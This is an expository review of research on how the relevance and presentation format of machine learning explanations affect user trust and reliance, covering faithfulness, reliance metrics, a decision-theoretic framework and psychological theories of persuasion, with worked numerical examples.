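# How the relevance and the presentation format of explanations affect user trust in machine learning systems

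## What relevance, format, trust and reliance mean and how they are measured

A machine learning system learns to perform a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Many of these systems are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a patient's scan, to one of several categories. Most modern classifiers combine so many learned numbers that even their developers cannot tell from them why an input was assigned to a particular category. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain these results. Developers can display the explanations next to the output of systems that advise doctors, judges, lenders and recruiters. In most of these settings a person makes the final decision, and the hope is that people who can see what a recommendation is based on will know when to follow it.

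Two explanations of the same output can differ in relevance and in format. Relevance is how much the features in an explanation bear on the task, as judged by someone who understands the task. Format is how the explanation presents those features, for instance as a chart, a highlighted image, a list of rules, a paragraph of prose or a conversation. There are theoretical reasons to expect either one to affect how much people trust a system. But the experiments that test this are hard to compare without knowing what each one measured, because researchers have used "trust" both for an attitude and for a behaviour.

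### One photograph, four explanations

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and it labels a photograph of a cat on a green sofa as "cat". Here are four explanations a designer could put beside that label.

| | Relevant features | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image | A red box covers the ears and whiskers | A red box covers the sofa |
| Sentence | "Cat, because of the pointed ears and the whiskers" | "Cat, because of the green sofa" |

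Moving across a row changes only the relevance, while moving down a column changes the format and, slightly, the content. The box shows where the ears are but not whether their shape or their colour counted, whereas the sentence states which of the two counted but omits the location. Few changes of format leave the content entirely unchanged, so studies that report varying only the presentation may have varied the content too.

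Somebody also has to decide which features are relevant. For *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues drew translucent red boxes by hand on 40 photographs of cats and dogs. They marked each photograph once over distinguishing features, such as eyes, ears, snout and paws, and once over background or nondescript patches of fur. Fourteen people then rated on a five-point scale how well each highlighted area distinguished the animal. The researchers counted a neutral rating as a failure, and revised or dropped any explanation for which fewer than 80% of the ratings matched the intended category. They called this property "meaningfulness"; other papers call it plausibility. Almost anyone can judge which features are relevant for cats and dogs, but only a clinician can do so for a chest X-ray, where a lay participant may find an irrelevant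 feature sensible.

The boxes imitate a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the prediction. LIME and SHAP are two common methods. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP averages the difference a feature makes across many combinations of the other features. Both can highlight the influential words in a text. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) used LIME this way on short biographies in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. These attributions are local explanations, which concern a single prediction; a global explanation describes how the model works in general.

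A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the label would have been "dog" if the animal had had floppy ears and a longer snout. An example-based explanation shows similar cases, such as three other photographs from the training data labelled "cat". A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content, such as "Cat, because the system analysed the photograph". Experimenters use placebic explanations to test whether the mere presence of an explanation influences people.

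### Relevance and faithfulness

Nothing so far establishes whether an explanation accurately describes the classifier. Suppose that most of the cat photographs in the training data came from living rooms. The classifier may then respond to sofas, which works as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. The box over the sofa would then be accurate, even though sofas are irrelevant to telling cats from dogs. The box over the ears would look better but hide the fact that the classifier responds to sofas. The box over the sofa is arguably the most useful of the four explanations, because a user who sees it learns that the classifier may label a dog on a sofa as a cat.

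Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility in this sense is somewhat wider than relevance, because a fluent sentence or a polished chart might convince people whatever features it mentions. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) instead ties plausibility to the user's understanding of how the model works, which differs from understanding the task. Under both definitions, an explanation can have either faithfulness or plausibility without the other.

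People worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Such explanations are easy to produce by accident. If a developer trains a separate component to imitate justifications written by people, it will produce the kind of reason people give, with no guarantee that the classifier used it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that large language models that explain their own answers have a similar problem, because their training favours explanations that read well and most evaluations reward the same quality.

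Users cannot tell researchers whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so users' ratings can only measure plausibility. The usual alternative is to change the input. For example, researchers can cover the sofa and see whether the label changes, then cover everything else and see whether it stays the same. Two standard scores formalise these tests. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output degrades without the features that the explanation ranked highest, and sufficiency measures how well the output holds up with only those features. For written explanations, *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes an equivalent test, in which researchers alter the input and check whether the stated reasoning follows the change in the output.

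All such tests are proxies that rest on their own assumptions, and their results can differ between tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic can always find an input for which the explanation is wrong.

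Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a heat map, a display that colours words by their supposed importance. The heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the heat map than without it, because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, yet the heat map would give a false account of how the model worked every time. An experiment on relevance can therefore show that people decided better, or trusted the system more, without showing that the explanations were faithful. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the researchers simulated the classifier and drew the boxes, so there was no model for the boxes to be faithful to. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of relevance on people, but with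 a real system one would also have to ask whether the relevant features were the ones it used.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system they depend on under uncertainty. This definition goes back to Lee and See's (2004) work on automation, which described the attitude as an expectation that the system will help the person reach their goals. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's recommendation or overrides it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) criticise many studies for treating the two as interchangeable, sometimes under the label of a "behavioral trust measure", and hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a nurse may follow a triage system she distrusts because she has no time to check it, while a confident specialist may trust the same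 system but still go by his own judgement.

Designers should aim for calibrated reliance, also called appropriate reliance, rather than simply for more trust and reliance. A user with calibrated reliance follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. An influential 2023 definition by Schemmer and colleagues requires users to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Both conditions matter because people can suspect that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway.

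Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments, published between 2020 and 2025, that measured calibrated reliance from people's behaviour. They found varied measures and little consensus on which to use. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature presumably uses cruder measures overall.

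### Asking people what they think of the system

The easiest way to measure trust is a questionnaire in which participants, after using the system, rate statements about how reliable or trustworthy they found it. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review collected subjective ratings. The most common was participants' confidence in their own decisions (eight studies), while five studies used a Trust in Automation scale and four used a rating of perceived trust. Such ratings measure trust as just defined, so they suit studies of whether an explanation changes people's attitude. But they concern the system as a whole, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case. Raees and Papangelis add that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

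Some questionnaires cover future behaviour instead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chat interface built on a language model, measured "intended reliance", the participants' stated willingness to rely on the interface for later decisions. This measure suited the study because the dashboard did not use AI and offered no recommendations to accept or refuse, but it does not show whether participants would actually rely on the interface.

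Perceived accuracy is the share of cases that a user believes the system gets right. Nourani and colleagues had each participant watch the simulated classifier label 40 photographs, with its true accuracy set at either 95% or 70%, and then predict whether it would classify each of 50 new photographs correctly. A participant who expects success on 35 of the 50 puts the accuracy at 70%. Unlike a trust rating, this estimate can be checked against the system's true accuracy, so 70% is too low for a system that is right 95% of the time. But the estimate gives no information about individual cases. A user can know that the system is right 80% of the time without knowing which cases it is likely to get wrong. Nourani and colleagues treat perceived accuracy as an indicator of trust, and concede that trust may also depend on whether the system's reasons seem appropriate.

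### Watching what people do: a 100-case example

Behavioural measures start with which recommendations people follow. For example, a system might advise on 100 yes-or-no decisions and be right in 80 of them. One group of users gets no explanation and follows 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. A second group sees explanation A and follows 95% of each. A third group sees explanation B and follows 95% of the right advice but only 50% of the wrong advice. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always produces a correct decision.

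| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| **Correct decisions (of 100)** | **68** | **77** | **86** |
| Agreement with the system | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice followed) | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Under-reliance (right advice rejected) | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the users of A also score higher on a trust questionnaire than the users without an explanation. A paper that reported only this result and their nine-point gain in accuracy would make the explanation look successful, even though the users of A are exactly as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. They have not learned to tell the two apart. Their accuracy rose because they follow more advice of both kinds and the system is mostly right. It would have been higher still, at 80 percent,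 if they had let the system make every decision.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues derive the general rule. Write *s* for the system's accuracy and *a* for the share of its advice that users follow. If users cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.8 this comes to 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which gives 68% when *a* is 0.8 and 77% when *a* is 0.95. The expression never exceeds *s*, so users who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice can at best match the system. To beat it, which researchers call complementarity, users must be able to spot some of its errors. Explanation B helps them do that. If the users of B had followed 86% of the advice at random, they would have averaged 71.6 correct decisions. They made 14.4 more because they were better than chance at choosing which advice to reject.

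Decision accuracy is nonetheless the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, with 16 of the 22 studies reporting it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl warn that an explanation can raise accuracy merely by making people follow an accurate system more often, or an inaccurate system less often. Agreement with the system, which eight studies report, is a worse measure on its own, since A would score higher than B on it. Agreement also does not determine accuracy. By the formulas of Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, someone who follows 86 of these 100 recommendations could make anywhere from 66 to 94 correct decisions.

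The over-reliance and under-reliance rates distinguish the three groups if researchers report both. Under-reliance alone cannot distinguish A from B. An explanation so off-putting that users rejected all advice would score perfectly on over-reliance, but those users would get only 20 decisions right. Of the reviewed studies, 13 report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance, so at least five report over-reliance without under-reliance. The gap between the follow rates for right and wrong advice is a useful summary. It is zero both without an explanation and with A, and 45 percentage points with B.

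### Advice after a first answer

The users in that example saw the advice at once, which researchers call a concurrent design. In a sequential design, people first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies used a sequential design because it lets researchers see how the advice changed people's answers. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the concurrent design because real decisions often include no independent first answer, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it.

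A hypothetical user, Ines, illustrates what the extra information adds. She works with the same system, which gives right advice in 80 cases and wrong advice in 20. Her own first answer is right in 60 of the 80 cases and in 12 of the 20. She keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it. When the system disagrees, she switches in 16 of the 20 cases where its advice is right and in 4 of the 12 where it is wrong. This raises her number of correct decisions from 72 to 84.

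Her final answers match the system's in 88 cases. In 68 of those she had given the same answer before seeing any advice, so raw agreement exaggerates the system's influence on her. The switch fraction, another measure that eight of the reviewed studies report, corrects for that by counting only the cases where she initially disagreed with the system. She switches to its answer in 20 of those 32 cases, or about 63%. The switch fraction does not measure whether switching improved her answers.

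Two newer rates do. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes behind them. When the user starts out wrong and the advice is right, changing the answer counts as correct AI reliance and keeping it as incorrect self-reliance. When the user starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer counts as correct self-reliance and changing it as over-reliance. Then:

- relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance), for Ines 16 ÷ 20, or 80%;
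- relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance), for Ines 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.

An ideal user scores 100% on both. These rates measure discrimination far better than agreement does, but they leave out every case where the user and the system started with the same answer, including shared mistakes. They can also rest on few cases. An accurate system makes few errors, and the user starts out right on only some of those, so Ines's 100 decisions supply only a dozen cases for the second rate.

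The term "over-reliance" still refers to several different measures. Under the older definition, Ines over-relies whenever her final answer follows wrong advice, including the 8 cases where she had made the same mistake unaided, so her rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Under the newer definition, she over-relies only when she abandons a right answer to follow wrong advice, which she did in 4 of the 12 cases where it was possible, or 33%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides those same 4 cases by all 32 initial disagreements, which gives 12.5%. If one paper reports that "over-reliance fell to 30%" and another that "over-reliance was 15%", a reader can therefore learn very little from the two figures about which explanation was better.

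A third scheme, used in two of the reviewed studies, classifies outcomes by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the schemes and shows that switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as appropriate reliance under one scheme and beneficial over-reliance under another.

Two other features of the 22 studies limit the conclusions these numbers can support. Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, which half of the 22 acknowledge as a limitation. The measures also work only when an answer is simply right or wrong, so they suit a classifier but not a system that drafts a report or holds a conversation.

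### Reliance as a bet

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also object, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, that "follow it when it is right, override it when it is wrong" does not distinguish between two failings. A user may misjudge how often the system is right, or may judge this correctly and still choose badly in a particular case. Stating the system's accuracy might correct the misjudgment, whereas bad choices call for better incentives or a clearer display.

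The conventional definition can also support opposite conclusions about the same users, as explanation A shows. Its users make 23 errors, 19 of them from following wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance. But they score 77, while the system alone would score 80, and they could close that gap by following it more. The definition also depends on hindsight. If a user has good reason to believe that the system is right 80% of the time and that they themselves are right 60% of the time, and nothing about the case suggests otherwise, then following the advice is the best choice. One time in five the advice will be wrong, and the usual count will record over-reliance. Calibrated reliance is still a sound goal, but it works less well as a count of the user's mistakes.

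Guo and colleagues therefore treat the user as someone who chooses between two advisers, the system and their own unaided judgement. They count reliance only where the two disagree:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = system's answer | system's answer ≠ own answer).

They then compare actual performance with two reference points. The baseline is the score from always following the adviser that is better overall. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideally rational person who sees the case and both answers, and picks the better adviser for each case. For Ines, the baseline is 80, from always following the system. If the cases contain enough information for an ideal chooser to settle every disagreement correctly, the benchmark is 92, because she and the system are both wrong in 8 cases. The difference of 12 correct decisions is the most that combining the person and the system could add.

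The shortfall from the benchmark has two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, Guo and colleagues calculate how an ideal chooser would score if forced to follow the system exactly as often as the real user did. Ines sides with the system in 20 of 32 disagreements, as often as the ideal chooser does. Her reliance loss is therefore zero, and all 8 of her lost decisions are discrimination loss (8 ÷ 12, or 67% of the available gain). Karl starts with the same first answers but follows the system in 26 of the 32 disagreements, including all 20 in which it is right. He scores 86. Nobody who followed it 26 times could have scored higher, so his whole shortfall of 6 decisions is reliance loss. Advice to defer less might help Karl, but it would not help Ines, who already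 defers the right amount.

This distinction changes the interpretation of some well-known earlier experiments. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test, with recommendations from a system about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not detectably improve performance, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the system more than was ideal, but find that this reduced performance only slightly and that most of the loss was discrimination loss. They also reanalysed a 2019 experiment in which Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser would barely have improved on always following it. No explanation could have made the team much better than the system alone, so a null result from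 such a task is weak evidence that the explanation was ineffective. In their third case, a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, the same participants performed better when they gave a probability than when they gave a yes or no.

The framework needs each user's unaided answer, which concurrent experiments do not collect. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, as texts are. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed data as fully representative. This gives the ideal chooser something close to hindsight and may make real people look worse than they are. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions.

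Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal chooser already extracts everything useful from the case and the recommendation. An explanation derived from those two therefore adds no information and cannot change the ideal chooser's decision. It can help only by letting real people see what the ideal chooser would have seen without it. On this view, LIME and SHAP describe the wrong thing because they report which features drove the output. Guo and colleagues suggest that users would gain more from information about where the system tends to be right and where it tends to fail.

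## Theories of why relevance or format would change trust

Even if an explanation cannot help Guo and colleagues' ideal chooser, it can change real people's minds, and researchers have at least five theories of how. Users may treat the features in an explanation as evidence about the system. They may rely on surface cues when they are not paying attention, or assume an explanation is true because it is clearly presented. They may respond to the mere fact that the system gives a reason. Or they may use the explanation to check the answer themselves. The theories disagree about whether relevance or format should matter, and sometimes about whether a given change should raise or lower trust. Much of the evidence comes from older psychology experiments involving photocopiers, brain scans and cold remedies, so it is only indirect evidence of how people react to a classifier.

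### Explanations as evidence about the system

A user may conclude that the cat classifier has learned what cats look like if its explanation highlights a cat's ears, and that it has not if the explanation highlights the sofa. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, observed this kind of reasoning when they asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with a system's help. Some participants used their beliefs about which features matter to find fault with the explanation. Some overrode the system because they already had a strong opinion about the answer, and some because they knew of a limitation of AI that made the prediction look unreliable. Most of the 26 had considerable experience with machine learning, so the general public may judge explanations this way less often.

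Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much difference such reasoning ought to make. Suppose a user thinks that the system is either a good model, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The user then watches it answer 40 questions and get 38 right, which is the record of the more accurate classifier in the cat-and-dog experiment. The odds in favour of the good model are now

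(0.9 ÷ 0.6)³⁸ × (0.1 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 4,900,000 × 0.0625 ≈ 307,000 to 1.

Suppose also that a poor model gives irrelevant explanations four times as often as a good one. A single explanation that highlights a sofa then divides the odds that the model is good by four, to about 77,000 to 1. Forty such explanations lower the odds much less than forty independent pieces of evidence would, because a faulty explanation tool could highlight the sofa every time even if the model is good. If the user allows a 1% chance that a good model comes with such a tool, forty irrelevant explanations can be at most 100 times as likely from the poor model as from the good one. The odds stay above 3,000 to 1, and the user's estimate of the system's accuracy should fall by about 0.01 percentage points.

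The relevance of explanations should matter more to people early on, and hardly at all once they have watched a system succeed many times. After five answers, four of them right, the odds favor the good model by only about 1.3 to 1. One irrelevant explanation shifts the odds to 3 to 1 against it and lowers the estimated accuracy from 77% to 67%.

Even after a long record, relevance should matter to users who expect new cases to differ from those they have seen. A classifier that responds to ears and one that responds to sofas might both label 95% of indoor photographs correctly. A record of 38 correct out of 40 would then be equally likely from either, so users could not tell them apart from their accuracy on any number of indoor photographs, but could do so from a faithful explanation. If 40% of the new photographs come from gardens, where the sofa classifier can only guess, its accuracy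 will fall to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%, while the ear classifier's will stay at 95%. An experimenter who finds that irrelevant explanations lower trust therefore needs to know what new cases the participants expected before calling the participants irrational.

Users can apply the same arithmetic to a single prediction. Suppose irrelevant explanations are four times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. If the system is 95% accurate, an irrelevant explanation lowers the chance that its answer is right to 83%, so the user should usually still follow the answer. If the system is 70% accurate, the chance falls to 37%, and on a yes-or-no question the user should choose the opposite answer.

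According to this theory, format should not affect trust as long as the features stay the same. Relevance should matter, but only as the user judges it, and that judgment may be wrong when the task calls for expertise. People may also fail to draw the inference. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that users who see an explanation that conflicts with their intuitions often find it easier to explain the conflict away than to reject the advice.

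### Attention and the two routes to persuasion

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that messages can persuade people by two routes. On the central route, which people take when they are motivated and able to think about the message, they examine the evidence and arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that have no bearing on the argument, such as a scientific-looking equation. Because drawing conclusions from features takes effort, the theory predicts that attentive users will respond to an explanation's relevance and inattentive users will respond to its format.

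Decent evidence shows that scientific-looking cues can persuade. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, cite experiments in which nonsense mathematics made research abstracts seem better and gratuitous jargon made messages for unproven medical remedies more persuasive. Something similar may happen with explanations. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people superficially treated a system's ability to explain itself as a sign that it was trustworthy. They also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who improved calibrated reliance by making people think harder, for instance by slowing them down, though this worsened the participants' experience. That experiment is especially useful because it changed attention directly. If researchers neither change nor measure attention, they can fit the two-route theory to almost any result by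 saying afterwards that participants who responded to relevance must have been paying attention and those who responded to format must not have been.

A change of format can also affect people by both routes at once, as research on trivial charts illustrates. In 2014 Tal and Wansink told people about a trial in which a new drug cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some participants also saw these two numbers as a bar chart. Of the 31 people who did not see the chart, 10 said the drug did not really reduce illness, compared with 1 of the 29 who saw the chart. Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart persuaded people because charts look scientific.

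Dragicevic and Jansen suspected that the chart had simply helped people grasp the size of the effect. They ran four replications with 623 people in total and tested understanding by asking how many of 20 people who would otherwise have caught the cold would still catch it with the drug. In the first replication, the chart reduced the average error by about a third but did not increase belief in the drug. Of those who saw the chart, 87% said the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who did not. In the later replications, the drug's effect was smaller and the text repeated the numbers as numerals. None of these gave clear evidence that the chart helped understanding. In the fourth, which used American participants as Tal and Wansink had, the chart reduced belief in the drug. Pooling all four replications, Dragicevic and Jansen estimate that the chart probably improved understanding slightly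 and very likely reduced persuasion.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a plain chart persuades by looking scientific, though a two-bar chart about a cold remedy is very different from a SHAP chart with a dozen features. The replications also raise a problem for experiments on explanations, because a chart and a paragraph can contain the same information but differ in how easily people extract it. If users trust a system more when its explanation is a chart, researchers need to rule out that the chart helped them understand before concluding that they fell for a superficial cue.

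### Ease of processing

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a piece of information, and people seem to treat that ease partly as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to judge short statements true when the colour of the print made them easy to read. If the same holds for explanations, a clear chart or a well-written sentence should raise trust in a system regardless of which features the explanation mentions or whether the recommendation is right.

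The fluency theory could also explain an effect of relevance, because relevant features may be easier to process. Users expect a box over a cat's ears but have to stop and think about a box over the sofa. An experiment in which relevant explanations raise trust therefore cannot rule out fluency as the cause. The experiment would also need to vary the legibility of the explanation separately, for example by blurring the boxes.

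One version of the theory is that a vivid picture makes the accompanying text more convincing because it is easy to process. Researchers have tested this with brain scans. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people rated the reasoning in a summary of neuroscience research more highly when the summary included a brain scan. After failing to build on this result, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the original study ten times with nearly 2,000 people, as described in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) report in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* that the pictures made little difference in those replications and three other studies.

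Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked 91 students to rate explanations of psychological findings on a seven-point scale. Some explanations included an irrelevant sentence about the brain, and others included both the sentence and a brain scan. The sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points. The scan added only 0.05, which is well within the range of chance, so adding a picture apparently does not make an explanation more convincing. The result is weaker evidence against fluency in general, because a scan gives people more to look at without making the text any easier to read.

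### The mere presence of a reason

The 0.88-point increase is harder to dismiss. A sentence with no bearing on the argument made the argument seem better, which suggests that people might respond to an explanation's form rather than its content. The classic evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which researchers asked 120 adults at a university photocopier to let them go first. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that when the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty, or "placebic", reason "because I have to make copies". It also reports that when the researcher had more pages, only 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, while 42% agreed when the researcher claimed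 to be in a rush.

Langer and colleagues proposed that people can respond to a request because it comes with a reason, without taking in what the reason is. For a machine learning system, this would mean that any explanation raises trust compared with none, and that neither its relevance nor its format matters much. The effect disappeared when the favour requested was larger, so it should also disappear when more is at stake for the user. The theory would then be a poor guide to how doctors or judges use explanations, though it might still predict how paid volunteers use them in an online experiment. Researchers have since tested placebic explanations, which give no real information, in software.

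The photocopier study supports less than people often claim. It divided 120 people among six conditions, an average of 20 per group, so the increase from 60% to 93% amounts to about seven people. Folkes repeated the procedure in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and found that compliance depended on the kind of reason given, which suggests that people were listening. Even so, the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the original, including 55 from 2023, and finds that some are uncritical.

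Research on irrelevant neuroscience is more extensive. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked novices, neuroscience students and experts to judge good and circular explanations of findings such as the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The circular one restated that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Adding that brain scans implicated the frontal lobes made the circular explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying with the addition.

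The extra words came in the middle of the explanation, where they may have hidden the circularity. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved them to the end, and they still raised ratings in four experiments with 385 students. In the first experiment, the irrelevant sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, while good explanations were rated 0.70 points higher than circular ones. In the second, these differences were 0.48 and 0.80 points.

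The subject of an irrelevant sentence affected the ratings, so form alone cannot explain them. A sentence of similar length about social science added only 0.18 points in the second experiment, which could be chance. Irrelevant sentences from genetics, physics, mathematics and other hard sciences scored about a third of a point below neuroscience in the last two experiments, although the students also held those sciences in high regard. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, so they take a statement about the brain as a proper explanation of behaviour. The students therefore responded to relevance but misjudged it. This supports the theory that people treat features as evidence, with the addition that they can be mistaken about which features are relevant. A lay person judging an explanation of a chest X-ray could make the same mistake.

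Students who did better on reasoning puzzles were no less susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience. This is some evidence against the two-route theory, although skill at reasoning is not the same as paying attention. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), 430 people with different levels of expertise rated explanations online, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In an earlier classroom test from the same paper, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation had a lower average rating with the irrelevant sentence (0.28) than without it (0.83), while the circular explanation's rating hardly changed.

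The mere presence of an explanation may still account for part of the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that gave a phenomenon an empty label.

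The effect of irrelevant neuroscience is also small on average. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and estimated it at a quarter of a standard deviation. They found signs of publication bias, and they expect the true effect in a new experiment to be between −0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations. Text had a stronger effect than brain images. The effect was also stronger on people's sense of satisfaction and understanding than on how convincing they found the material or on the verdicts they gave as mock jurors. If explanations of classifiers work the same way, irrelevant content will affect trust ratings more than reliance.

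### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld focus on people's decisions rather than their attitudes. They argue that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify for themselves whether the recommendation is correct.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If the system says only that there is a way through, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. In many computational problems, finding a solution may likewise take exponentially long, but checking one is quick. Explanations that let users check answers can help even when the system is usually wrong. Suppose a person classifies images with 80% accuracy and a system with only 10%, but its explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. The person can accept the system's correct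 answers and classify the remaining images alone, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Most explanations in the literature do not allow this kind of checking. Suppose a system labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. The highlighted phrases are relevant, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. To find that out, the user has to read the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. Fok and Weld call such an answer plausible but wrong. Conversely, a system can be right for the wrong reason. A user who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer, and even a user who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

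So neither relevance nor any particular format guarantees that users can check the answer. If a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, that sentence is enough to verify the answer, although the display looks the same as in the film review. Format matters insofar as it makes checking quicker or slower. Chen and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that supports this, showing that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against simply deferring to the system. Faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because a valid path through the maze is valid whether or not the system found it that way.

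The theory has a precedent in research on groups. Psychologists have found that the better a member can demonstrate a correct answer to the others, the more likely the group is to adopt it. A member can prove the answer to a mathematical puzzle this way, but not a point of judgement or taste.

Fok and Weld also list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people using the system did better than either people or the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the tasks differ in many other ways. They also describe verification as a spectrum. For example, a path that hits a wall shows that the system's explanation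 is wrong, but not that the maze has no solution. Allowing for such partial verification makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute.

The study by Chen and colleagues is a possible counterexample to Fok and Weld's view. It showed participants two similar past cases, with the system's prediction and the true answer for each. Two similar people's incomes don't verify a third person's income, yet participants with these examples did better than either people or the system alone. With feature-based explanations they did not, and they over-relied on the system. The result is exploratory and comes from 26 people, but it suggests that an explanation can also help by showing when a system is unreliable, without verifying any particular answer. Fok and Weld accept that some explanations reveal flagrant errors. For example, a doctor should worry if a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark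 outside the lung. But they think explanations this revealing are rare.

### Where the predictions conflict

| Theory | Relevant instead of irrelevant features | Clearer format, same features |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the system | More trust, especially after a short record or if new cases may differ | No change |
| Two routes | More trust among attentive users | More trust among inattentive users |
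| Ease of processing | More trust only if relevant features are easier to take in | More trust, whether the system is right or wrong |
| Mere presence | No change | No change |
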